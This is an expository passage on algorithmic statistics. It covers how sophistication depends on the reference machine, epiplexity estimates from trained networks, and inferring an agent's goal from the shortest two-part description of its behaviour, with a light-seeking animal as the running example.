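Underfitting means that too little of the information ends up in the model. Bloem and colleagues produce it with the clocked interpreter, which is total because it always stops. They set its time limit with the Ackermann function, which is computable but grows faster than a tower of powers whose height is the input.

Whether the clocked interpreter could replace the 100-bit light rule depended on the interpreter's own length. Bloem and colleagues show that some reference machines make it win for every ordinary string. We can build one from any U by adding a bit:

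- The program 0 prints an index for the clocked interpreter.
- The program 1p, for any p, does whatever U does with p.

On the new machine, the index of the clocked interpreter has complexity 1 bit, and every other string is exactly one bit more complex than on U. If the shortest program for x on U finishes in time, x can be described by the interpreter, which takes 1 bit, and its input, which takes K_U(x) bits. The total equals the complexity of x on the new machine, so the interpreter qualifies as a model of x with no slack. No model is simpler, so every such x has sophistication 1 bit.

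Bloem and colleagues illustrate the loss with television. Sophistication was supposed to distinguish broadcasts with landscapes, dialogue and plot twists from white noise, which is complex but dull. With this machine, none of those features count as structure.

### A penalty on every model but the singleton

Overfitting is the opposite case, where the model also contains the noise. The singleton {x} is always a sufficient model, but so far it has not been chosen because a simpler model was also sufficient. Bloem and colleagues show that for some reference machines, every other model gives a longer total description of x than the singleton does, by a constant that can be as large as we like.

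A choice of numbering and reference machine can add a penalty of 1,000 bits to every model except the singletons. In one such choice, an index that begins with 1 stands for the function that prints the rest of the index, whatever its input. These functions are the singleton models. Every other function has an index that begins with 1,000 zeros, and the reference machine prints such an index only when the program contains 1,000 extra bits. The invariance theorem still holds because 1,000 is a constant. But at any slack below about 1,000, the singleton is the only model that qualifies for a typical string, so the string's sophistication is its entire complexity.

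Bloem and colleagues present this as a dilemma. If sophistication equals Kolmogorov complexity on every machine, it adds nothing. If the two are equal on only some machines, sophistication isn't invariant.

The table gives the sophistication, in bits, of the light-following animal's record on three machines, leaving out small constants. The clocked interpreter takes 150 bits on the ordinary machine.

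| Reference machine | Slack 10 | Slack 500 | Slack 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Machine with a 1-bit interpreter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine with a 1,000-bit penalty | 2,958 | 2,958 | 1,100 |

McAllister objected that the effective complexity of a string without a physical interpretation is near zero, equal to the string's full complexity, or arbitrary. In 2012, Adriaans dismissed this objection as "simply wrong". The table shows the first two outcomes for a single record.

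A longer record doesn't necessarily reduce the reference machine's effect on sophistication at a fixed slack. With the 1,000-bit penalty and a slack of 500, a record of a million trials has a sophistication of more than 286,000 bits, nearly all of it describing lapses. For prediction, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that a strange machine can make arbitrary predictions after a short sequence, but that its influence disappears as the sequence gets longer, and that we can lengthen any sequence by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of it. We could refuse to use such a contrived machine, but the treatise concedes that it is hard to agree on a formal definition of a "natural" one.

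Bloem and colleagues conclude from these problems that it "may be impossible to objectively quantify the sophistication" of an object. This claim goes further than their constructions, which refute only particular definitions. In the talk, they acknowledge that their arguments for the wider claim are informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong.

### What the structure curve preserves

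The best reply is to use the whole structure function instead of a single number. Suppose that switching from machine U to machine V changes the complexity of every string and every model by at most b bits. The number of bits needed to pick x out of a finite set depends only on the size of the set, so it doesn't change. Any set available at model complexity k on U is available on V at k + b or less, and the same holds in the other direction. The structure function therefore moves left or right by at most b bits.

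We can translate this into sophistication. A model whose two-part code is within c bits of the shortest description on U is within c + 2b bits on V, because the model and the string's own complexity may each shift by b. So

soph_(c + 2b)(x) on V ≤ soph_c(x) on U + b,

and again the machines can trade places. The curve of sophistication against slack is the same on both machines, up to a constant shift along each axis. That is more accurate than the logarithmic precision with which the curves for sets, functions and distributions agree.

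This answers the overfitting argument. The light rule still qualifies on the penalty machine, at slacks from about 1,000 to 8,042 bits instead of 0 to 7,042 on the ordinary machine. Its drop on the structure function is still 7,042 bits high. After a million trials, the range runs from about 1,000 to 714,500 bits, so a shift of 1,000 hardly matters. We get the singleton only if we read the curve at its extreme left edge.

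Even with this reply, the size of the rule is known only to within b. The animal's 100 bits became 1,100 on the penalty machine, and no amount of slack brings them back to 100. The only general bound on b is the length of a translator between the two machines, which may be many thousands of bits for everyday programming languages. So on any reasonable machine, we can tell from the long record that a simple rule saves over 700,000 bits, but not whether that rule takes 100 bits or 1,100.

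The underfitting argument still holds, because the clocked interpreter is on the curve of every machine. Its length varies with the machine but is always a constant, and from that point on the curve of any ordinary string stays close to the sufficiency line. For example, the million-bit travel guide, whose shortest program has 300,000 bits, has nearly the same curve as a string of 300,000 coin tosses followed by 700,000 zeros. Both curves start at about 1,000,000, drop almost at once to about 300,000, and then follow the line down to zero. They differ by at most a constant, and we are ignoring constants.

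The two arguments therefore leave little room for a suitable slack. One small enough to exclude the interpreter may be too small to absorb the differences between machines, so the value may depend on the machine. This problem affects a rule of 100 bits but not Shen's string u, whose regular part is 300,000 bits on any machine, up to a constant. The theory of such strings and its connection with logical depth are among the results that Bloem and colleagues still find interesting.

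### Choosing the models in advance

Underfitting can occur only when the models include an interpreter. Vitányi notes that the problem doesn't arise in the common model classes of statistics. A family of bell curves, for instance, contains nothing that could run a program. Vereshchagin and Shen describe restricted classes, which allow only certain kinds of model, as one attempt to bring algorithmic statistics closer to practice. They say that the field is still more theoretical than practical, and that a big gap separates it from machine learning.

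Limiting running time does not restrict the class of models enough. The class of all programs that stop within a trillion steps includes an interpreter that runs other programs for a billion steps, and that interpreter can replace most other programs in the class. The class has to be restricted by what its members can express.

We might allow only look-up tables as models of the animal. A table of memory m predicts each choice from the lit side and the last m choices, so it takes 2^(m+1) bits, one for each possible situation. With m = 0 there are four tables: go to the light, avoid the light, always go left, and always go right. The rule "go to the light" takes 2 bits, the number of exceptions takes 13 and their positions take 2,858, for a total of 2,873 bits plus a few to state m. Larger tables don't help, because the lapses are unrelated to earlier choices.

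This class contains no interpreter, and its code lengths come from a formula, so they don't depend on a reference machine. We can find the best table by counting, since in each situation it predicts whatever the animal did more often. We can stop at m = 10 because a table with m = 11 needs 4,096 bits, more than the whole description we already have. *Loss-Complexity Landscape* (2025) similarly applies the trade-off behind the structure function to narrow classes, in experiments with linear and tree-based regression models.

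If we restrict the class of models, we lose the guarantee that it captures every regularity. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* shows that a two-part code can match every other code up to a constant only if its class of models is computationally universal, and that strictly minimizing the length of such a code is not computable. A narrow class can miss a pattern entirely. Suppose again that the animal lapses on every twentieth trial. No small table can express this, because the tables have no way to count trials, so the 500 lapses stay in the random part and take 2,858 bits to describe. If we add rules of the form "except on every r-th trial, starting from trial s", with r and s at most 100, the lapses take about 14 bits and move into the regular part.

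The light rule also now takes 2 bits to describe instead of 100, although the animal's behavior is the same. The other 98 or so bits specified what a lit side is and how a rule uses it. That information is now in the definition of the class, whose bits we don't count. A narrow class therefore works like a reference machine with short names for the rules we expect. It has the same nickname problem, except that we now choose the nicknames openly.

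Vitányi writes that choosing a distortion function, which measures how far a model falls short of the data, is a selection of which aspects of the data are relevant and which are noise. Compression of a sound file can drop the frequencies nobody hears because someone has decided that hearing is what matters. Gell-Mann and Lloyd's constraints depend on an observer's judgment about which features a theory must explain. Restricting the class of models also requires judgment, because someone must list the allowed explanations before looking at the record. Koppel and Kolmogorov allowed every computable model so that no one would have to draw up such a list. For the animal that lapses on every twentieth trial, whether 500 lapses count as noise or as part of the rule depends on whether the list includes periodic exceptions, and a biologist has to decide whether it should.

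## What can be estimated for behavior that is actually observed?

Sophistication and effective complexity fail on certain strings that come from proofs, but such strings almost never appear in observed behavior, such as a biologist's record of 10,000 maze trials. But no program can compute the size of the regular part of such a record, so researchers measure related quantities instead.

### How rare are the troublesome strings?

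The universal probability of x, written m(x), is the probability that a computer prints x and halts when the bits of its program are chosen by coin tosses. It equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, so strings with short programs get high values. If a program of ℓ bits generates records with the help of coin tosses, m(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that this program produces x, again up to a constant factor. A process with a short program will therefore almost never produce a member of a set whose total universal probability is tiny.

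Bauwens proved a bound of this kind for m-sophistication, which converts running times into bits much as Busy Beaver depth does. We run all programs in parallel and add up the universal probability of everything they have printed so far. This sum grows toward a fixed limit, and t_k is the first time it reaches the number formed by the first k binary digits of that limit. With zero slack, the m-sophistication of x is the smallest k for which a shortest program for x halts by time t_k.

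The strings whose m-sophistication exceeds i have a total universal probability of at most 2^(1−i). Let each string x have weight 2^(−K(x)). By time t_i, the first i digits of the sum of these weights are in place, so at most 2^(−i) of the sum is still missing. If a string's m-sophistication exceeds i, its shortest program has not halted by then. The best program found for it so far is at least one bit longer than the shortest, so at least half of its weight is missing. The total weight of these strings is therefore at most twice 2^(−i), or 2^(1−i).

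For i = 100, the bound is 2^(−99), or about 1.6 × 10^(−30). For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the same bound applies, up to a constant factor, to the probability of a score above 1,100 bits. A longer program weakens the bound because it might contain halting information and copy it into the record. Since m-sophistication cannot rise as the slack grows, the bound at zero slack also covers strings whose value would drop sharply with a few more bits of slack.

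Vereshchagin and Shen bound the probability of non-stochastic strings, which are typical only in very complex sets. The n-bit strings that are not typical, to within order log n bits, in any set of complexity at most α have a total universal probability of at most 2^(−α) times a power of n. The explanation, which goes back to Levin, is that such strings contain about α bits of halting information, and for any fixed string u, the strings that share at least d bits of information with u have a total universal probability of at most 2^(−d). A random process is no more likely to produce halting information than any other particular bits. Vereshchagin and Shen regard it as a philosophical question whether non-stochastic strings appear in the real world.

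These bounds do not cover every version of the measure. Bauwens conjectures that ordinary sophistication has no bound like the one for m-sophistication, because a minimal sufficient statistic can contain much information unrelated to halting. Antunes and colleagues note that some experiments can produce high scores with non-negligible probability on the version that requires strong statistics. This is consistent with the bounds, because a string can have a simple model that no short total program can compute from it, and it then scores high on the strong version without containing much halting information. Banerjee describes the extreme case, "strange" strings, which have no strong minimal sufficient statistic. The ordinary curve doesn't identify them, since for every possible shape of curve there are also strings whose strong models do about as well as ordinary ones.

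The earlier problem of catch-all models also affects ordinary records. The clocked interpreter can model anything that a short program prints quickly, and random processes have a similar model. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* describes it for any short program that uses coin tosses. The model for a typical output x is the set of all outputs about as probable as x. Describing this set takes only the program and on the order of log n more bits, and x is almost always typical in it. The sophistication of a physical system such as a cup of coffee therefore never becomes large, and the same reasoning applies to an animal whose behavior a short random program could simulate.

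### Why no procedure homes in on the value

A search for short programs approaches K(x) from above, because each discovery can only lower the estimate. An estimate of sophistication can rise or fall. Suppose the slack is 10 bits and the shortest description we have found for the animal's record has 3,000 bits. A 90-bit model with a total of 3,005 bits then qualifies, because the limit is 3,010. If we later find a description of 2,958 bits, the limit drops to 2,968, the 90-bit model no longer qualifies, and the estimate might rise to 100. The estimate would fall again if we then found a simpler model that meets the new limit.

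A procedure that runs forever can eventually settle on the m-sophistication of a string, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Bauwens showed that a procedure that only raises its estimate, or only lowers it, cannot approximate m-sophistication to within k − 2 log k bits, up to a constant, where k is the true value. For k = 1,000, that is an error of about 980 bits. The same limit applies to coarse sophistication, which adds the slack to the score.

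Proof doesn't help much either. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system of axioms has a constant L such that the system can't prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, although nearly all long strings have complexity above L. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the same must hold for sophistication, since a highly sophisticated string is also complex. They put L at no more than a few thousand bits for typical machines.

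The theorem also makes it hard to show that a regular part is small. To prove that the light rule is a sufficient model for a million trials, we would have to show that the record has no description much shorter than 286,000 bits, a length far above L. We assumed this when we said the lapses had no pattern. With a real animal, we can test for particular patterns, such as a lapse on every twentieth trial, but we can't rule out all of them.

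### A simulated cup of coffee

In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette tried out a computable substitute on a simulation of cream mixing into coffee. Cream floating on coffee and a uniform mixture are both easy to describe, but the states in between look more complicated. The researchers wanted a number that would rise and then fall as the cream mixed.

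The cup is a square grid of cells, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each cell holds one particle, and at each step the program picks one pair of neighboring cells with different contents and swaps them. In the non-interacting version, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and at each step every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction.

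They first tried to estimate sophistication directly, with an algorithm that replaces repeated symbols with entries in a codebook and uses the codebook's size as the estimate. The results were noisy and showed no trend. They then estimated what they call apparent complexity, the amount of information left after smoothing. They replaced each cell with the average over a small square around it and rounded the averages to three levels: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. They estimated complexity by the size of the smoothed grid after compression with gzip, a common file compressor, and entropy by the compressed size of the unsmoothed grid.

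In both versions, entropy rose over time, while complexity rose to a peak and then fell. The peak's height grew in proportion to the grid's side length (linear fits gave r² of 0.98 for the interacting version and 0.97 for the other). The maximum entropy and the time to reach the complexity peak both grew with the number of cells, which is the square of the side length.

Part of this came from the rounding. If the average amount of cream changes smoothly from top to bottom, some row lies on the border between two levels. Tiny fluctuations there push neighboring cells to different sides of the border, and the compressor has to record a meaningless random pattern. The corrected method used seven levels and moved any cell within one level of its row's majority value to that value. With this correction, the peak survived in the interacting version, while the curve for the non-interacting version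 flattened to a low value.

A proof supports the flattening. Non-interacting particles wander independently, so if the left and right edges of the grid are joined, the expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its row and the time. If the averaging squares are large enough, chance deviations almost never exceed one level. The corrected image can then be computed from the side of the grid, n, and the number of steps, t, so its complexity is at most log n + log t plus a constant, or about 20 bits plus the constant for n = 100 and t = 10,000. With ten levels, however, the squares must be much wider than 10√(3 ln(2n²)) cells, which is about 55 cells when n = 100, so the evidence for the flattening on a grid of that size is experimental.

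Nobody had a matching proof that the interacting version becomes complex. File compression gives only an upper bound on complexity, so gzip may be missing a short description of the mixed states. The argument about short random programs shows that these states have low sophistication in any case, so the measured peak must be in some other quantity. Smoothing allows only one model for each grid, which is the set of all grids that look the same after smoothing. Sophistication takes the minimum over all sufficient models, and it can be either larger or smaller than apparent complexity.

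The analyst also has to choose how to smooth the data. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette justify averaging over neighboring cells by arguing that particles affect only their neighbors. For a behavior record, the natural counterpart is averaging over neighboring trials. If we divide the light-following animal's 10,000 trials into blocks of 100 and count the lapses in each, a slow improvement with practice would show up. But lapses on every twentieth trial would give exactly five per block, which after rounding looks the same as random lapses at a steady 5% rate, so smoothing would erase the pattern.

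The rounding problem also applies here. If lapses are random and we place the border between four and five lapses per block, about 44% of the blocks fall below it and 56% above. Recording which side each block falls on takes about 99 bits, as many as the whole light rule.

### Limiting the observer's computing time

*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* suggested another way to avoid the problem, by limiting the computing resources of the programs that describe the object. Finzi and colleagues show that the obvious way to do this fails. If we replace C(x) in Koppel's definition with the length of the shortest program that prints x within a time limit, the clocked interpreter becomes a sufficient model of every string, not just of those that are quick to compute.

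Their own measure, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), differs in two ways. It applies to a random variable X, such as a whole dataset drawn from some source, instead of a single string. And each model is a probability distribution, given by a program P that can do two things within T steps: draw a sample, and compute the probability of any given string. Among these models, we choose the one that minimizes

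|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over X. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, S_T(X), and the second is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). If two programs tie, the shorter one wins.

The requirement to compute probabilities excludes the clocked interpreter. We can easily sample from it by feeding it random bits. But to find the probability of a given string, we would in general have to count the inputs that print it, which could take 2^1,000 runs for 1,000-bit inputs. A model of travel guides therefore has to contain the grammar itself to predict them well.

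There is also no slack to choose, but the method still trades model bits against data bits at a fixed rate, as coarse sophistication does. The chosen model can therefore change abruptly when two models nearly tie.

Pseudorandom numbers show how much difference the time limit makes. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. If it stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most a few hundred bits, because a short program containing the seed can print it. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy is nearly the full million bits and the epiplexity is close to a constant. To this observer, an animal that chose sides with such a generator would look as random as one that tossed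 coins.

The result depends on averaging over seeds. If X were a single fixed output, the best model would be the short program with the seed written into it, and the output would no longer look random. Someone with one record of one animal must therefore first treat it as a sample from some source, for example by cutting it into stretches and assuming they are independent. Epiplexity does fit the convention of treating the observations as given, because in its conditional form the model receives one variable, such as the lit sides, and only has to predict the other, such as the choices.

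Proving that epiplexity is large is as hard as proving that sophistication is large. Finzi and colleagues show that epiplexity can grow at least in proportion to log n, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). The evidence for larger values comes from experiments.

### Estimates from trained networks

Nobody can search through all fast programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks that can be trained and used within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. They estimate how many bits a network has learned from its training data, because counting its parameters would greatly overstate the size of a large model trained on little data. The simpler of their two estimates is the area under the training curve above its final level. Suppose a learner guesses at random for the animal's first 140 trials, with a loss of 1 bit per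 choice, and then follows the light rule, with a loss of 0.286 bits per choice. The area is 140 × (1 − 0.286), or about 100 bits. A slower learner would give a larger estimate for the same animal.

The other estimate trains a student network on examples generated by a teacher network and adds up the bits needed to communicate those examples to someone who already has the student. This gives an actual code for the trained network, but takes 2 to 10 times as long as the area estimate. The area estimate is usually several times larger than this one, although the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

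The first experiments used cellular automata, which repeatedly update a row of zeros and ones. A rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbors, and there are 256 such rules. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

| Rule | Behavior | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | looks random | maximal | almost none |
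| 54 | moving patterns that collide | medium | high |

All three rules are equally short. With unlimited computing time, a program could apply the rule 48 times, and the regular part would be tiny in each case.

Another experiment with rule 54 gradually raised the computing budget. At low budgets, networks that directly predicted the row 64 steps later did best, and their epiplexity grew with the budget. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning more and more of the moving patterns and their collisions. Past a certain budget, networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule. The size of the regular part therefore depends on the observer's computing budget, but doesn't always grow with it.

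Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on online chess games, writing either the moves or the final position first. Inferring the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves, which is mechanical. Putting the position first gave higher entropy and, at larger budgets, higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, the two groups did equally well at chess puzzles, but the networks trained with the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

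A comparison of 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images found the most epiplexity in text and the least in images, where over 99% of the information counted as random. Even in text, the regular part was a tiny fraction of the total. The same study derives a formula for the limit of unlimited computing power, using published measurements of how language models' error falls with more data. For a trillion tokens of text, the formula gives about 90 billion bits of epiplexity out of some 2.7 trillion bits in total, or 3%. This is an area estimate, so it's probably several times too high.

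Finzi and colleagues expect that the remaining errors, such as those from considering only one network design, will not hide large differences between datasets. The estimates are therefore more useful for ranking datasets than for measuring the size of the regular part of any one dataset.

The estimate also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies epiplexity to markets and considers a program that simulates financial crises. A risk model can learn a great deal from the simulated price paths, but if it is also given the simulator's code as public information, the epiplexity of those paths can collapse. Similarly, the regular part of the light-following animal's behavior shrinks if the observer already knows the light rule.

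Chess also shows that the two kinds of measure can differ greatly for the same player. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program that searched every line of play to the end would play perfectly, given enough time. With unlimited computation, the regular part of a perfect player's moves is therefore very small. No real computer can finish that search. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained through self-play, instead relies on a network with tens of millions of parameters, and an observer with similar computing power would need a comparably elaborate model to predict its moves.

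## How could an agent's goal be read off the regular part?

The regular part of the light-following animal's record is the instruction "go to the light", which is also how most people would state the animal's goal. This suggests that we could find the best two-part code for any agent's behavior, then treat the model as the agent's goal and the remaining bits as its mistakes.

### Goals as models

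A candidate goal g is a program that reads the observations y and prints, for each trial, the choice that serves the goal best. For "seek light", this list of ideal choices, g(y), is simply the list of lit sides. An agent that pursues g with k deviations produces a list that differs from g(y) in exactly k places. The set of all such lists, S(g, k), can serve as a model. For a record of n choices, its two-part code takes about

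K(g) + K(k) + log [n! / (k! (n − k)!)]

bits, with y given for free. The terms cover the goal, the number of deviations, and the trials on which the deviations fall. For the animal, the first two terms come to 100 bits and the last to 2,858.

At a given slack, the inferred goal is the g in the simplest of these sets whose total is within the slack of the shortest description. Nobody can compute the shortest description, so in practice we would measure slack from the shortest total among the candidates we have tried. The method also yields k, a measure of how reliably the agent pursues the goal.

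Only sets of the form S(g, k) count as models here. This excludes the clocked interpreter, because the bits that follow the model can only list deviations. As with any restricted class, we have to choose this one before looking at the record.

Many goals don't settle every choice. An animal that cares only about food has no reason to prefer either arm when both are empty. Each such trial adds one bit to the random part, as a coin toss would. A goal that leaves most choices open therefore shortens the description very little, and we would need a long record to detect it.

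Counting all deviations alike is also crude, because an agent may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose the lamp is dim on half the trials, and the animal lapses on 9% of the dim trials and 1% of the bright ones. The overall rate is still 5%. A distribution with two lapse rates describes the choices in about 2,586 bits, compared with 2,864 for a single rate. The 278 bits saved easily exceed the bits needed to add a second rate and a condition to the model. The goal is still light, but the model now also includes how much brightness matters to the animal.

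### Mistakes and contrived goals

The method allows for imperfectly rational agents. If every choice had to serve the goal, a single lapse would rule out "seek light". Here the first lapse in 10,000 trials adds about 13 bits to the description, and by the time there are 500, one more adds only about 4. We can keep a goal despite exceptions as long as the choices it predicts correctly save more bits than the exceptions add.

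The method also penalizes contrived goals. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research program on the mathematics of intelligent agents, Vanessa Kosoy notes that we can credit any policy (a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations) with a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. For our animal, that goal is "make exactly these 10,000 choices", which is the singleton model again. Its total ties with that of "seek light", but the method rejects it because it is far more complex.

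A goal can also be partly contrived. Suppose we add 100 of the animal's lapses, picked at random, to the goal as listed exceptions. The list makes the goal about 803 bits longer but the random part only about 447 bits shorter, so the total grows by about 356 bits. Exceptions are worth adding only if a short rule covers many lapses at once.

### Two candidate goals

Suppose the experimenter also recorded where food lay. Food was on the dark side in exactly 200 of the 10,000 trials, and the animal went to it every time, which accounts for 200 of its 500 deviations from "seek light". The goal "seek light unless food is on the other side" leaves 300 deviations, which take about 1,938 bits to locate. Assume this longer goal takes 160 bits to describe, an illustrative figure like the 100 bits for "seek light".

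| Candidate | Bits for the goal | Deviations | Bits for the random part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal (all lists of choices) | a few | none defined | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Seek light | 100 | 500 | 2,858 | 2,958 |
| Seek light unless food is on the other side | 160 | 300 | 1,938 | 2,098 |
| Make exactly these choices | 2,098 | 0 | 0 | 2,098 |

When the slack is below about 860 bits, the simplest qualifying model is "seek light unless food is on the other side". Between 860 and about 7,900 bits it is "seek light", and above that the simplest model gives the animal no goal. "Seek light" is a worse answer than the first because it makes the description 41% longer than necessary.

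The food clause's length of 60 bits depends on the programming language, but its place in the goal hardly does. The clause shortens the random part by 920 bits, so it belongs in the goal at zero slack in any language that can express it in fewer than 920 bits. At these rates, the reduction grows by about 92 bits for every 1,000 trials, while the clause's length stays the same.

With less evidence, the method would leave the clause out. Near 500 lapses, each lapse that the clause explains saves a little over 4 bits, so the clause must explain 15 of them to save the 60 bits it takes to state. Adding to the model that the animal is especially careful when food is at stake would save only about 9 bits, probably fewer than it would take to state, even though the animal never lapsed on the 200 trials with food on the dark side.

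If nobody had recorded the food, the 200 lapses would look random, like lapses caused by unrecorded noises, and the method would return "seek light" even at zero slack.

### Dennett's patterns with noise

The works that support this method come from philosophy, the study of artificial agents and control theory. None of them uses sophistication or effective complexity, but they share the idea that attributing a goal or a belief is justified when it shortens the description of behavior.

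The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) asked in *Real Patterns* whether beliefs and desires are real. We use them all the time to predict what people will do, but they may not correspond to distinct structures in the brain. Dennett proposed a criterion based on compression, in which a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, which lists every element in turn.

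Dennett's main example is a frame of 900 black and white dots, made by a program that prints alternating black and white bars and then adds noise. One way to describe the frame is "ten black followed by ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions". If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 725 bits. A bit map of the frame takes 900, which leaves 175 bits for stating the bars and the number of exceptions. If half the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes about as many bits as the bit map, and the frame no longer has a pattern to find.

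These descriptions are two-part codes, with the bars as the model and the exceptions as the random part. Dennett notes that, depending on our purpose, we sometimes need all the exceptions, sometimes need to know only that the pattern is "bar code with 25% noise", and sometimes ignore the exceptions. S(g, k) corresponds to the second case, since it contains the number of deviations but not their positions.

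The same paper describes two observers, Jones and Brown, who see different patterns in one set of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates a lot of noise. Brown finds regularity in some of what Jones calls noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with a 5% error rate. Both make money by betting on what comes next. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance, and Jones replies that an illusion would not make anyone rich.

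In our example, Jones would hold that the animal seeks light, and Brown would add the food clause. Suppose they bet on every choice at even odds, each staking the fraction of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Jones, who expects to be wrong 5% of the time, stakes 90% on each trial, so a win multiplies Jones's money by 1.9 and a loss leaves a tenth of it. After 10,000 trials, Jones has 2^7,136 times the original sum and Brown has 2^8,056 times. The final sum doubles for each bit that a model saves over the raw list.

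By Dennett's criterion both patterns are real, because each gives a shorter description of the data than the bit map does. Under the stricter test of a two-part code with little slack, only Brown's qualifies. Dennett doesn't rank the two, because Brown has to work harder for each prediction, and in the same time Jones can make more bets at good odds. Description length doesn't measure the effort of using a description, so a two-part code can account for that effort only through the choice of slack.

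Two goals can tie even without slack. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown interpreting the beliefs and desires of a woman named Ella. Their interpretations agree on most points but sometimes predict different things, even on a matter of life and death. Each is right on some of these occasions, and neither can find a pattern in the other's successes that would improve their own account. Dennett concludes that both interpretations may be equally good, with no deeper fact about which is correct. Similarly, two goals of equal length could each leave 400 deviations, on different trials, and the method would return both.

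Dennett also doesn't require the agent to represent its goal. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, although nothing in the bird represents them. Dennett thinks that evolution and learning can produce regular behavior in the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that beliefs are real only if the same pattern also appears in the brain's structures. The method uses only behavior, so it can find a goal in Dennett's sense but gives no evidence of one in Fodor's.

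Before we look for a goal, we have to interpret the agent's movements as choices, for example by translating a recording of the animal's muscles into moves "toward the light". Millhouse (2021) proposes to judge a pattern by how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having it. If the pattern fits well, a short program can compute the interpretation. Millhouse argues that this supports a stronger realism about patterns than Dennett's. Under this proposal, we would also have to count the length of the program that turns movements into a behavior string, which we have left out so far.

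### Short descriptions as a mark of goals

In *Goals and short descriptions* (2020), Michele Campolo argues that goal-directed policies are the ones with short descriptions. Campolo starts with two programs, compared by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that play tic-tac-toe equally well. One searches the possible continuations of the game, and the other looks up each move in a table. If the winning conditions changed, the searching program would still win, but the table would be useless.

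Campolo writes a policy as a string with one action for each possible observation. A policy filled in at random has a complexity roughly equal to the number of observations. A policy trained to leave a maze might instead get a reward for reaching the exit and the same small penalty everywhere else. Given the map of the maze, a short program can compute this reward, and a training procedure of fixed length turns the reward into a policy. This description stays short however large the maze is, and the same reward works in other mazes.

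For any policy, even a random table, some reward function will produce it. But a reward function that assigns an unrelated value to every square is as long as the table. According to Campolo, what matters is how complex the reward is compared with the size of the environment.

Campolo measures the complexity of the whole policy without separating its regular part from its noise, but one of the examples comes close to a two-part code. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks at random from the best few. Campolo regards it as having more or less the same goal as an agent that always takes the best option. If the quantilizer picks among ten options each time, each choice adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to the random part, and the model is still the ranking.

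A commenter on the post pointed out that a short description is not enough to make a policy goal-directed. A policy that always chooses action A is about as simple as a policy can be, but we would hardly say it has a goal. Campolo agreed, because such an agent does nothing to make sure it can still perform A if circumstances change. The exchange ended with the suggestion that this agent's only "goal" concerns its own output, and that we might require goals to concern something less local.

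The counterexample applies to our method too. If an animal goes left on every trial, the method returns the goal "go left" with no deviations, as it would for a marble that always rolls down the left side of a tilted box. We can't use code length to distinguish a goal from a habit when the record comes from a single unchanging situation.

A better record would cover many situations. Suppose we move the walls of the maze between sessions, and describing a fixed route to the lamp takes 30 bits for each new layout. Describing the goal "reach the lamp by the shortest path" takes, say, 200 bits, but only once. After seven layouts the routes take 210 bits, so the goal is the shorter description, and its advantage grows with every further layout. If the animal merely repeats the turns that worked in the previous layout, stating the goal doesn't shorten the description, because almost every choice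 counts as a deviation from it.

### Goals that are easier to state than to achieve

Another commenter asked Campolo about a chess program like AlphaZero. Suppose 50,000 bytes of code train a network with a billion parameters, and 100 bytes are enough to recognize checkmate. We could take any of these three numbers as the complexity of the trained player. Its Kolmogorov complexity can't be much more than 50,000 bytes, because a program can contain the training code and run it first, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. The network's size matters only if the measure also counts computation.

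Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence makes use of this gap between stating a goal and achieving it. It involves a policy π, a utility function U, and a prior ζ, which describes what the agent expects of its environment. The policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if we can find some U and ζ such that every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

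K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here ζ₀ is the universal prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ), the number of bits it takes to get from ζ₀ to ζ, serves as the complexity of the prior. So any policy that does as well as π needs at least g bits more than the goal and the prior together.

The definition excludes contrived goals. If U rewards exactly what π does, then U is about as complex as π, and π itself is one of the policies that do at least as well. The inequality then prevents g from being large. The definition also allows π to make mistakes, because it compares π only with policies that do at least as well.

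Using K here creates a difficulty because "the best policy for U and ζ" is itself a short description. Whenever a program can carry out that description, K of the best policy is hardly more than K of U and ζ together. Kosoy at first concluded that the definition fails without limits on computing resources, but then realized that it still works because the best policy for a prior like ζ₀ is uncomputable. Only an uncomputable policy can reach the maximum score.

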